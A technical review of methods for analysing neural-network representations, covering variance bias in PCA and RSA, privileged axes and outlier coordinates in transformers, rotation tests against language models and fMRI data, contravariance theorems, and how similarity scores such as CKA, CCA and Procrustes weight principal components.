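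On a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature. The network identified the easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept only two components, but it performed at chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four. Training on additional easy features pushed the hard feature into even later components. Lampinen and colleagues think this may explain why Friedman and colleagues (2023) found that transformers simplified with PCA could work well on familiar data but fail on harder tests.

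They also confirmed that the network used both features. For each one, they steered the network in both directions along the difference between its average activations with and without the feature. This flipped the network's answers for that feature and didn't affect its other answers, except when the steering was extremely large. The hard feature needed less steering, as its lower variance would suggest.

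### What causes the difference

Features learned earlier tend to account for more variance. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between the two but did not close it.

Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, exclusive or is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute it as "either but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which produce different intermediate activations. To account for all such methods, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every combination of the inputs relevant to the hard feature. The gap remained large when the network learned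 both features simultaneously, but it vanished when the network learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

Features present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because even if each feature's two averages were the same distance apart, the variance would be proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the common one. In transformers, features explained more variance if the model had to report them earlier in its output or if they had more possible values.

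Features that are harder to learn sometimes account for more variance than easier ones. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to classify the colour, texture and shape of single objects. Convolutional networks without residual connections favoured colour, the easiest feature, but ResNets, which have these connections, favoured shape, which they learned most slowly. Simple networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, also slightly favoured the hard feature. Because variance depends on several influences, researchers cannot correct for it by assuming that small components always represent the difficult features.

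### Similar activations, different computations

These differences in variance also affect representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures the distances between a network's representations of different inputs and correlates them with the same distances in another network. High-variance features influence these distances most. Under RSA, a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one.

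Lampinen and colleagues also trained five networks on each of several combinations of tasks and compared them using representational similarity analysis (RSA). Networks trained only on hard tasks appeared less similar to other networks trained on the same tasks than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. Using cosine distance, which depends less directly on variance, gave similar results. The hard tasks allow many internal solutions, so their variance is spread over dimensions that differ between networks. A researcher relying on RSA would conclude that networks trained on the same hard tasks have little in common, although they compute the same functions. For the same reason, a dimension that cannot be recovered from other networks may still be essential to the network that has it.

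Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how little a system's representations can, in principle, reveal about its computation. This technique allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result that, when decrypted, matches what the same step would have produced from the original data. A system built this way could carry out an orderly computation even though PCA, RSA and linear decoding detected none of its features.

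The example proves that a computation does not need a readable representation, but it is little evidence of how likely trained networks are to lack one. Cryptographers design these schemes to hide information, and computing with them is too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may push brains and neural networks towards simpler formats. In their own networks, both features had to be linearly readable from the penultimate layer, because a linear readout of that layer produced the outputs.

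### Decoding and causal tests

The differences in variance have real effects, so one could object that they are not a bias. It takes a larger disturbance to flip a feature with more variance. Such features also influence later learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations, and both features predicted the label reliably and equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. The 2025 paper accepts much of this, but criticizes the conclusions that researchers draw when they treat the features with the most variance as everything a network computes.

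On this view, analysing representations remains useful because the leading components revealed a feature that the network used, and the similarity between the two-task and easy-task networks reflected a computation they shared. Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and if changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. The easy and hard features both meet these criteria, so combining decoding with intervention can identify a feature that PCA ranks low because it explains little variance.

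The network's two outputs depend on at most two dimensions of the penultimate layer, so ignoring variance altogether would mean counting the noise in the other dimensions.

Causal tests can also miss features, because researchers usually choose what to change by using PCA, regression or clustering, and a feature that these methods miss never gets tested. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm another's contribution, making the first look like the only mechanism. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of the network's behaviour and checking whether the known features account for all of it. In the two-task network, changing the easy feature never alters the answer about the sum of the four inputs, so something else in the activations must determine that answer.

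## Whether a network's own axes are arbitrary

PCA replaces a network's native axes with new ones. This loses nothing if the native axes are arbitrary, meaning that training could just as well have produced any rotated version of them. But if the architecture or training procedure makes features tend to line up with certain axes, the layer has a privileged basis, which PCA does not take into account.

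### Which operations allow a rotation

A linear map can compensate for a rotation of its inputs. If a layer passes its activations h to the next layer through a weight matrix W, rotating h to Qh and replacing W with WQᵀ changes nothing downstream, because WQᵀQh = Wh.

If a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, later weights cannot generally undo a rotation of the axes. Suppose networks A and B both use rectified linear units, and B's axes are turned by 45 degrees relative to A's. An input at (1, −1) in A becomes (1, 0). The same input is at (0, −1.41) in B and becomes (0, 0), as does an input at the origin, so no later weights in B can separate the two inputs.

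Both cases occur in a transformer. Its residual stream is the running vector x that each layer reads from and adds to. One kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), computes a set of hidden units and adds the result to the stream:

x ← x + W_out η(W_in x).

The nonlinearity η acts on each hidden unit separately, so the architecture privileges the hidden units' axes but not the coordinates of x. If we rotate x to Qx and replace W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out, the hidden activations stay the same and the update rotates with x. The attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, also read and write through linear maps, so rotating all these weights together gives a model that computes the same function with different residual coordinates.

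Normalisation layers can break this symmetry slightly. LayerNorm, a common choice, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. Both steps depend on the axes, whereas dividing the whole vector by its length does not.

The optimiser can also favour certain axes, even when the finished network does not depend on them. Suppose the error falls fastest when two weights change in the direction (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves in that direction whatever the axes. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so its first step is along (1, 1). On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the steepest direction is (2.83, −1.41), so Adam steps along (1, −1), which is the direction (1, 0) on the original axes.

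### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that a few residual coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why these outliers line up with single coordinates. A large feature in a random direction would add only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, or 1/36 in their model, which had 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. Yet 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer had outliers.

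They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a normal distribution. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. The outliers remained when the model used a version of LayerNorm with no preferred axes. Rotating the weights of a trained model barely changed its performance, which suggests that rounding errors were not the cause either. Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When every layer used the same rotation, the outliers moved to the axes on which the layers computed, and the stream had a kurtosis of 3.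 When each read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished. Both models performed as well as the original, so transformers do not need a privileged residual basis, although ordinary training produces one.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the effect to the Adam optimizer after ruling out other explanations. A later experiment with a 12-million-parameter language model supports this, because the effect disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam.

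Nonlinearities can align activations with particular axes even when the network isn't trained with Adam. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) used gradient descent with momentum to train small networks to compress and reconstruct images. In one of them, the nonlinearity acted along 48 chosen directions in a layer of 24 units, instead of along the units' axes. Bird swept a cone of about 26 degrees around the layer's activation space and counted the activations inside it. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions. Across the experiments, activations did not align with the unit axes when the nonlinearity acted along other directions.

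### From looking at images to the rotation test

A network can have privileged axes that no other network shares. Early work on units tested, one network at a time, whether single units were easier to interpret than other directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a unit and those that scored highest along a random direction. They used a network that read handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. Both sets of images looked coherent, with digits sharing similar strokes, for example. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the whole space, rather than individual units, carries the meaning in a network's high layers.

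This method would miss a modest advantage for units, because if a layer places similar images close together, the images furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another. The result may also depend on the layer. Khosla and Williams plotted the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer and found clear edge detectors, which mostly disappeared when they rotated the filters at random.

The rotation test replaces such judgements with a score. It starts with one network's activations X and another system's responses Y to the same inputs.

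1. On a training set of inputs, match each unit of Y with the unit of X that correlates with it most strongly.
2. Keep these pairs, and average their correlations on held-out inputs.
3. Rotate X part of the way towards a random set of axes and repeat the first two steps, until the rotation is complete.
4. Search for the rotation of X that gives the highest score.

The held-out inputs matter because the best of many correlations can be high by chance. With 376 training inputs and 768 units unrelated to the target, the best-matching unit would correlate with the target at about 0.17 on the training set, but at about zero on new inputs.

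Any rotation consists of turns in separate planes, each by its own angle. The gradual rotation multiplies these angles by α, so α = 0.3 turns every plane by 30% of its full angle. If the native axes were arbitrary, they would be equivalent to a random set, and rotating them would not change the expected score. A score that falls as α rises from 0 to 1 therefore shows that the native axes match the target better than random ones. The search in the last step may stop before it finds the best rotation, so the true maximum could be higher.

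### Soft matching

In the first step, several units of Y can have the same partner in X, and some units of X may have none. A wide layer can then look similar to layers that are unrelated to each other. Suppose X and Y each have three units, with no correlation between the two sets, and Z has six units that copy all of them. Every unit of X and every unit of Y then has a perfect partner in Z.

Khosla and Williams avoid this by making every unit count. Their soft-matching score is

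s(X, Y) = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of the total weight that links unit i of X to unit j of Y. The shares cannot be negative. Those of each unit in X must add up to 1/N_X, and those of each unit in Y to 1/N_Y, where N_X and N_Y are the numbers of units. The maximum is over all tables P that meet these conditions. In the example, each unit of X has a third of the weight but its copy in Z can take only a sixth. The other half of the total must go to unrelated units, so X and Z score 0.5. For layers of equal size, this reduces to the one-to-one matching score.

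Khosla and Williams applied the rotation test with this score to ResNet20 and VGG16, two convolutional networks trained to classify small images. The score was highest on the native axes and fell steadily with rotation in both early and late layers. This held for networks that differed in random seed, architecture or training data (CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which has more categories).

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the work to brain recordings and to convolutional networks trained on natural sensory stimuli. They found that axes were consistent across people, across networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. The shared axes also had practical advantages, such as fewer active neurons and less wiring. De Varda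 and colleagues report that the full paper covers vision and hearing, and that native axes there come much closer to the best rotation than in language models.

To test whether shared axes help a network perform, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers while pushing the axes of one layer towards or away from those of a reference network. The classifiers pushed towards the reference were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. However, the soft matching used in training also rewards similar geometry, so these classifiers may have benefited from copying useful features rather than particular axes. Pushing a third group towards a randomly rotated copy of the reference would separate the two explanations.

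### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the test to the residual streams of 12 language models, where the architecture gives little reason to expect shared axes. The models came from six families and had between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Three were Mamba models, which are not transformers. The researchers used the nearest-match rule and also counted strong negative correlations as matches.

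The comparison between models used responses to 627 sentences and paired a small model, Pythia-160M, with each of the others and with a second copy trained from another seed. The average score was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The two copies of Pythia matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it lowered the other pairs' scores.

The second target was the human brain, recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) while participants read the same sentences. fMRI measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. With rotation, the average correlation between a voxel and its best-matching unit fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. These correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the more reliable voxels that de Varda and colleagues selected,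 responses to the same sentences correlated at only 0.089 and 0.131 between two sessions.

The remaining targets were linguistic features. Some were yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and others were people's ratings of words, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is.

| Target | Mean fall in correlation after random rotation | Comparisons with a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
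| Brain, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct category for a noun | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The best rotation found beat the native axes for every model and every target. For linguistic features the difference was large, and a single rotation fitted to all the features scored within 0.015 of those fitted to each task separately. But these features need only 23 of the models' hundreds or thousands of axes. For a single feature, the search can also point one axis in whichever direction predicts the feature best, much like fitting a linear readout. The comparison therefore shows that combining many units predicts a feature much better than the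 best single unit does.

De Varda and colleagues also fitted linear readouts directly and examined their weights. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer axes in the native basis than in randomly rotated bases.

The advantage of native axes over random ones developed mostly during training. In five sizes of Pythia, the researchers compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed and data order. Before training, native axes scored on average 0.003 higher than random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. By the end of training the difference was 0.014, and it grew most later in training, after about 60 billion tokens.

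### What a small, consistent gap supports

If rotation were equally likely to raise or lower the score, it would move all 12 comparisons in the same direction only about once in 2,000 times. The native axes are therefore very unlikely to be completely arbitrary, although the comparisons are not fully independent, because all the pairs include the same Pythia model and four of the models are versions of GPT-2. This consistency does not measure the size of the effect. Based on the squared correlations, a matched unit explains about 7% of the variance on the native axes and 6% on random ones.

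The random score of 0.25 also doesn't measure shared axes. Suppose two networks share a signal that accounts for a quarter of the variance of every unit in both. Any unit in one network then correlates with any unit in the other at about 0.25, and many other sets of axes would give about the same result. Leading principal components can produce this kind of similarity because most directions in the activation space contain some of each component.

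When de Varda and colleagues repeated the brain analysis with all the language-responsive voxels, the native axes scored about a third of the way from random axes to optimised ones, the best rotation found, in both experiments. Random, native and optimised axes scored 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in the first experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the second.

An average gap also does not show how many units are special. A gain of 0.02 could come from a slight advantage for every unit, or from a gain of 0.4 in 5% of the units. Interpreting a particular unit therefore requires evidence about that unit. The 2026 case for studying neurons directly also requires such evidence, and it concerns MLP hidden units rather than the residual stream.

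An effect this small is more sensitive to analysis choices. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because these tokens often had enormous activations that inflated the results. When they counted only positive correlations as matches, the advantage in the second brain experiment became marginal. They attribute the drop to the largest GPT-2 model, whose late-layer units all vary in the same direction along one shared axis. The choice of layer mattered less, since the average gap was positive for all eight targets at each of four depths.

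### When agreement up to a linear map forces the axes to agree

The theory of why networks might share axes starts from the idea that difficult tasks have few solutions, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins called the contravariance principle. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn this principle into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if the individual units match after reordering and rescaling. Activations here are the values just before the nonlinearity.

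Their first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then every unit that the task uses in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the other network. To see why, suppose that, before rectification, two layers have the activations of A and B, which differ by a 45-degree rotation. A rectified linear unit has a kink at zero, so the next layer of the first network responds to a₁ and a₂ with kinks along the lines a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0. In the second network the kinks are along b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 0, which are diagonal to the first pair. A linear map cannot move or remove a kink, so it can match the next layers only if the kinks already coincide, which requires the units to match.

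The argument only covers units whose kinks affect the network's output. The inputs must take the unit's activation both above and below zero, and the next layer must give the unit a nonzero weight. If a network of this architecture needs at least m such units to reach a given level of performance, and the layer has d units, the theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of the units match. For example, if a task needs at least 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% have counterparts.

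Nobody has measured m/d for large networks. Yamins and Nayebi think it is often moderate or high, partly because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use the extra units. But a network may use units it doesn't need, and only the units it needs count towards m. They propose estimating m by removing units or retraining narrower networks.

A further theorem assumes that two networks are weakly aligned only at a final layer, rather than in successive layers. If no layer contains redundant units, the networks' units then match in every earlier layer too. The exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. This is reassuring only if training does not favour those exceptions, which Yamins and Nayebi leave open.

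Real networks never agree perfectly, so they also prove an approximate version. If e is the error of the best linear map at layer s, the fraction of units in an earlier layer r that match with accuracy θ is at least

1 − e² (L_r² ⋯ L_{s−1}²) / ((1 − θ)² d_r),

where d_r is the number of units in layer r and each L limits how much the error can grow from one layer to the one before it. These limits multiply. With ten layers and L = 2 for each, the product of their squares is about a million, so the error must be roughly a thousand times smaller than with L = 1 to give the same guarantee. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate these constants for real networks, so the theorem does not yet say how much agreement to expect in a particular pair.

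They conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little when tasks are hard enough, but acknowledge that this does not follow for every measure. If one network has ten copies of a unit and another has one, both have the same axes and a linear map relates their activations, but the distances between inputs can differ greatly. The similarity measures RSA and linear CKA therefore need a correction for redundant units.

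For transformers, the theory implies shared axes among MLP hidden units and shared attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer), but not shared residual coordinates. So the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found in the residual stream needs another explanation. They suggest that Adam may encourage some residual coordinates to receive most of their input from a few MLP units, whose tuning would then recur across models. Running the rotation test on the MLP units would test both ideas, since the theory predicts a larger advantage there.

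### Replacing native axes with principal components

A comparison based on principal component scores gives the same result at every stage of the rotation test, so it cannot detect shared native axes. In the residual streams of language models, it seems to miss little, about 0.02 in correlation between models. It probably misses more in convolutional networks, where the native axes are closer to the best rotation, and it may also miss more in MLP hidden layers.

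Random axes are a low standard, however, and principal components may do better than either random or native ones. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, compared all three using one person's brain responses to photographs. They fitted a regression from a network's activations to the responses, kept only the dimensions with the largest weights and fitted it again. In some vision transformers, a small share of the native units predicted the responses as well as the same share of components, even though these layers had no nonlinearity at their outputs. They had expected components to need the fewest dimensions, since PCA concentrates variance in a few components. Networks with the same architecture concentrated the predictive information in fewer units when they were trained to match images with text, or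 trained without labels, than when they were trained on labelled images.

Outlier coordinates could produce such a result, because they can make native axes and principal components coincide. Suppose one residual coordinate has a standard deviation of 20 and the other 1,279 vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The first component then lies along that single coordinate and carries 24% of the variance. Standardising before PCA would give every coordinate the same variance, so the outlier would no longer determine the first component. If two transformers agree on their leading component, it is therefore worth checking whether that component is spread over many coordinates or consists mainly of one.

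## How similarity scores weight the components

Researchers who compare whole layers usually reduce two activation matrices to a single similarity score. Most common scores amount to comparing every principal component of one network with every component of the other and adding up the results. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to high-variance components. This difference in weighting alone can give the same two networks 0.91 on one score and 0.09 on another.

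### Three scores as weighted sums

Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices of two networks for the same n inputs. The table XXᵀ has one row and one column per input, and each entry is the inner product of two inputs' activations. Its eigenvectors uᵢ are the scores on the principal components of X, rescaled to length 1. Its eigenvalues aᵢ are the variances of those components multiplied by n − 1. In the same way, YYᵀ has eigenvectors vⱼ and eigenvalues bⱼ. Now let

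cᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ)²,

which is the squared correlation between the inputs' scores on component i of the first network and on component j of the second.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, measures how closely the two tables agree. Since XXᵀ = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ and YYᵀ = Σⱼ bⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ, multiplying matching entries of the tables and adding up the products gives Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼcᵢⱼ. Dividing by the sizes of the two tables keeps the score between 0 and 1:

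CKA = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼcᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢ aᵢ² · Σⱼ bⱼ²).

Linear regression predicts each unit of X from all the units of Y and reports the fraction of the total variance explained. The components of Y are uncorrelated, so the fractions that they explain of component i add up to Σⱼ cᵢⱼ. Each component of X then counts in proportion to its variance:

R² = Σᵢⱼ aᵢcᵢⱼ / Σᵢ aᵢ.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a direction in each network such that the scores along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search for pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean of the squared correlations is

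CCA = Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ / p₁,

where p₁ is the smaller of the two widths. No eigenvalues appear, because CCA gives the same result after whitening, which makes all the variances equal.

### One large component and ten small ones

Suppose each network has one component with eigenvalue 10 and ten components with eigenvalue 1, so the large component carries half the variance. If the networks share only the large component, its scores are the same in both, and every other component is uncorrelated with everything in the other network. Then c₁₁ = 1, all the other c's are 0, and

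CKA = (10 × 10)/(10² + 10 × 1²) = 100/110 = 0.91,

R² = 10/20 = 0.50,

CCA = 1/11 = 0.09.

If the networks share only the ten small components, CKA falls to 10/110 = 0.09, R² stays at 10/20 = 0.50, and CCA rises to 10/11 = 0.91.

Which score is most useful here depends on the source of the large variance. If it comes from many units carrying copies of one signal, CKA gives that signal more weight just because it is repeated. But the variance may be large because the network represents one distinction between inputs much more strongly than the others, and CCA ignores that difference in strength.

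*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that CKA and CCA both measure how well the best linear readouts from two layers agree, averaged over a range of decoding tasks. Two layers can therefore score high even if their readouts agree poorly on a particular task, such as one that depends on a component with little weight.

### Other common scores

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards the small components before applying CCA. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual practice of keeping enough components to retain about 95% of the variance. In the example, the score depends on this threshold. A threshold of 99% keeps all 11 components and gives the same results as CCA. A threshold of 50% keeps only the large component, so the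 score is 1 if the networks share it and 0 if they share only the other ten.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every canonical correlation but gives more weight to directions that contribute more to the units of one network. The weight is the sum, over those units, of the absolute inner products between the direction's scores and the unit's activations, so it depends on the native axes. For example, a signal whose inner product with a single unit is 1 gets a weight of 1. If a 45-degree rotation spreads it over two units, the inner products are 0.71 each and the weight is 1.41. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns PWCCA into regression R².

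Procrustes alignment minimises ‖Y − XQ‖², the total squared distance between matching inputs, over all rotations Q. The minimum is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖\*,

where ‖YᵀX‖\* is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values, so it emphasises the largest ones more. When components match one to one, each singular value is √(aᵢbᵢ). In the example these values add up to 10 in both cases, and dividing by the total variance of 20 gives a similarity of 0.50. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, divide each matrix by its overall size first, which puts the minimum squared distance between 0 and 2. Here it would be 1. Some studies also truncate first: *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) aligns only the first 15 principal components of each population of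 neurons.

RSA can compare systems of different kinds because it uses only the distances between inputs. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) built tables of these distances for brain regions and for 37 vision and language models in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*. A squared distance is a sum of squared differences, one per component. If the component scores are independent and normally distributed, a component with ten times the variance of another contributes a hundred times as much to the variation in the table. RSA with squared distances and ordinary correlation then gives the same 0.91 and 0.09 as CKA. Other distances, or a rank correlation, would change these values.

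Reordering the units does not affect any of these scores, but they differ in which other changes affect them. The last two columns give the results for the example.

| Score | Ignores rotation | Ignores overall scale | Ignores any invertible linear map | Large component shared | Ten small ones shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| RSA, squared distances | yes | yes | no | 0.91 | 0.09 |
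| Regression R², X from Y | yes | yes | for Y only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes, normalised | yes | yes | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared CCA | yes | yes | yes | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| SVCCA, 99% threshold | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same subspace | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no | depends on axes | depends on axes |

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, advise choosing a score that ignores exactly the changes that leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. Rotation is not always such a change, because in some word representations each axis has a fixed meaning, such as a scale from dark to bright, and rotating the axes destroys that meaning.

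There are also intermediate choices between CCA and CKA. A method called canonical ridge replaces the weight aᵢbⱼ with

aᵢbⱼ / ((aᵢ + κ)(bⱼ + κ)),

where κ is a constant. With κ = 0 all weights are equal, as in CCA, and as κ grows the suitably normalised score approaches CKA. In the example, κ = 1 gives 0.25 when the networks share the large component and 0.75 when they share the small ones. κ = 10 reverses these values. Kornblith and colleagues considered the method less useful for exploratory work because someone has to choose κ.

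### The case for and against ignoring scale

The main argument for CCA is that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map, just as they can undo a rotation, so two layers related by such a map can serve the rest of the network equally well. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, argued for this reason that similarity scores should ignore such maps.

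Brain research provides another argument for flexible linear comparisons. Yamins and Nayebi point out that neurons and network units both respond to the stimulus in highly nonlinear ways, so a linear map is unlikely to match one set to the other by chance. Linear fits also tend to pair early layers with early visual areas and later layers with higher ones. The flexibility that comes from having many units would not explain this pairing. However, untrained networks often predict brain responses above chance too, so some of the match comes from the architecture.

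Against this, Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score that ignores every invertible linear map is useless when layers are too wide. Let X and Y be two activation matrices with n inputs and p units, where p is at least n, and suppose that the rows of each matrix are linearly independent. Adding p − n suitable rows to each gives two invertible square matrices, X′ and Y′. Let M = X′⁻¹Y′. Then X′M = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XM = Y. Since the score s ignores invertible linear maps,

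s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) = s(Y, Z)

for any third matrix Z. The score therefore cannot distinguish X from Y. Centring removes one dimension from the inputs, but the same argument works with n − 1 in place of n. With 500 images and a layer of 4,096 units, CCA would normally give a perfect score even to a comparison between a trained network and random noise. Regression has the same problem when the network used as the predictor is that wide. Some convolutional layers have more units than there are images in the whole training set. Even with more inputs than units, chance agreement raises the scores and needs a correction.

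Collecting more inputs solves this problem, but Kornblith and colleagues also object that CCA discards scale, which they consider informative. As evidence that scale affects learning, they cite the order in which linear networks learn and the popularity of batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. They add that distances between images in activation space depend mainly on the large components and have proved useful, for example for transferring the style of one picture to another. Rotations, by contrast, do not affect plain gradient descent if the initial weights have no preferred direction. This argument about rotations does not apply to Adam, because its updates depend on the axes.

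They also tested directly whether two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights share their large components. They multiplied each eigenvector uᵢ of one network's table, XXᵀ, by the other network's table, YYᵀ. If the networks share a component, YYᵀ should stretch uᵢ by about YYᵀ's eigenvalue for that component and hardly change its direction. This was true for the largest components but not for most of the others. In the layer just before the output, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes.

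However, this test can miss small components that the networks share. Suppose a component has a counterpart in the other network that explains 99% of its variance and has an eigenvalue of 1. If the remaining 1% overlaps with a component whose eigenvalue is 100, multiplying by YYᵀ gives a result that points mostly along the large component. Its cosine with the original eigenvector is only 0.2, so an almost completely shared component would look unshared. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that small components do not recur, though it is good evidence that large ones do.

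### Tests with a known answer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for similarity scores. If two networks have the same architecture but different starting weights, layer 5 of one should score as most similar to layer 5 of the other. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each score was highest for the matching layer among about nine candidates.

| Score | Correct layer in convolutional networks |
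|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |

Guessing would identify the right layer about 11% of the time. But the layers differ in width, and a wider layer can fit any target more easily, which may cause CCA and regression to select the wrong layer.

CKA's advantage over CCA did not carry over to transformers, where every layer has the same width. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten English-to-German translation models and compared their 12 sublayers at four points in each. Depending on the point, mean squared CCA identified the right sublayer 87.8% to 95.3% of the time, and linear CKA 73.6% to 95.6%. CCA did better at three of the four points. The exception was just after the network multiplies each channel by a learned scale, a step that raised CKA's accuracy from 78.6% to 95.6%.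 CCA stayed at 87.8% because rescaling channels does not affect it. The learned scales were therefore consistent enough across the models to help identify a sublayer.

Ding and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, a transformer for text. Averaged over five pairs of models with different seeds, the PWCCA distance between the two models' seventh layers was greater than the distance between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. The CKA distance between the two seventh layers was smaller than the distance between layers 4 and 7 of the same model. Procrustes separated layers only when they were four or five apart.

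Their second test removed principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and measured how well a linear classifier could still tell positive from negative film reviews. A similarity score passed if the removal became detectable by that score before accuracy fell too far. They counted the removal as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between models trained from different random seeds.

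| Score | Components removed before detection | Accuracy at that point, from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The CKA formula explains this result. For a representation and a copy that lacks some of its components, CKA equals the square root of the share of Σaᵢ² that remains in the copy. In the earlier example, removing all ten small components removes half the variance but still gives a CKA of √(100/110) = 0.95. The corresponding Procrustes similarity is 0.71. Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes because it did reasonably well in both tests and in larger benchmarks that compared distances between representations with differences in accuracy.

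### How preprocessing changes the weights

Centring, standardising and removing components before scoring all change the eigenvalues, and thus the weights. Without centring, the mean activation behaves like an extra component on which every input has the same value, so it matches perfectly between any two networks. Suppose the eigenvalues in the example are variances and each network's mean activation has a squared length of 100. Two networks that share none of their components would then have an uncentred CKA of 10,000/10,110 = 0.99.

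Standardising can change the components completely. Consider two units with the covariance matrix

[[100, 3], [3, 1]].

Unit 1 has variance 100, unit 2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 3. The angle θ between the first component and unit 1 satisfies tan 2θ = 2 × 3/(100 − 1), so θ is 1.7 degrees. The first component is therefore almost identical to unit 1, and it accounts for 99% of the variance. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation gives both a variance of 1 and leaves their correlation at 0.3. The first component then lies at 45 degrees and accounts for 65% of the variance. With two standardised units, any positive correlation, even 0.01, gives 45 degrees, so the angle doesn't measure how strongly the units are related.

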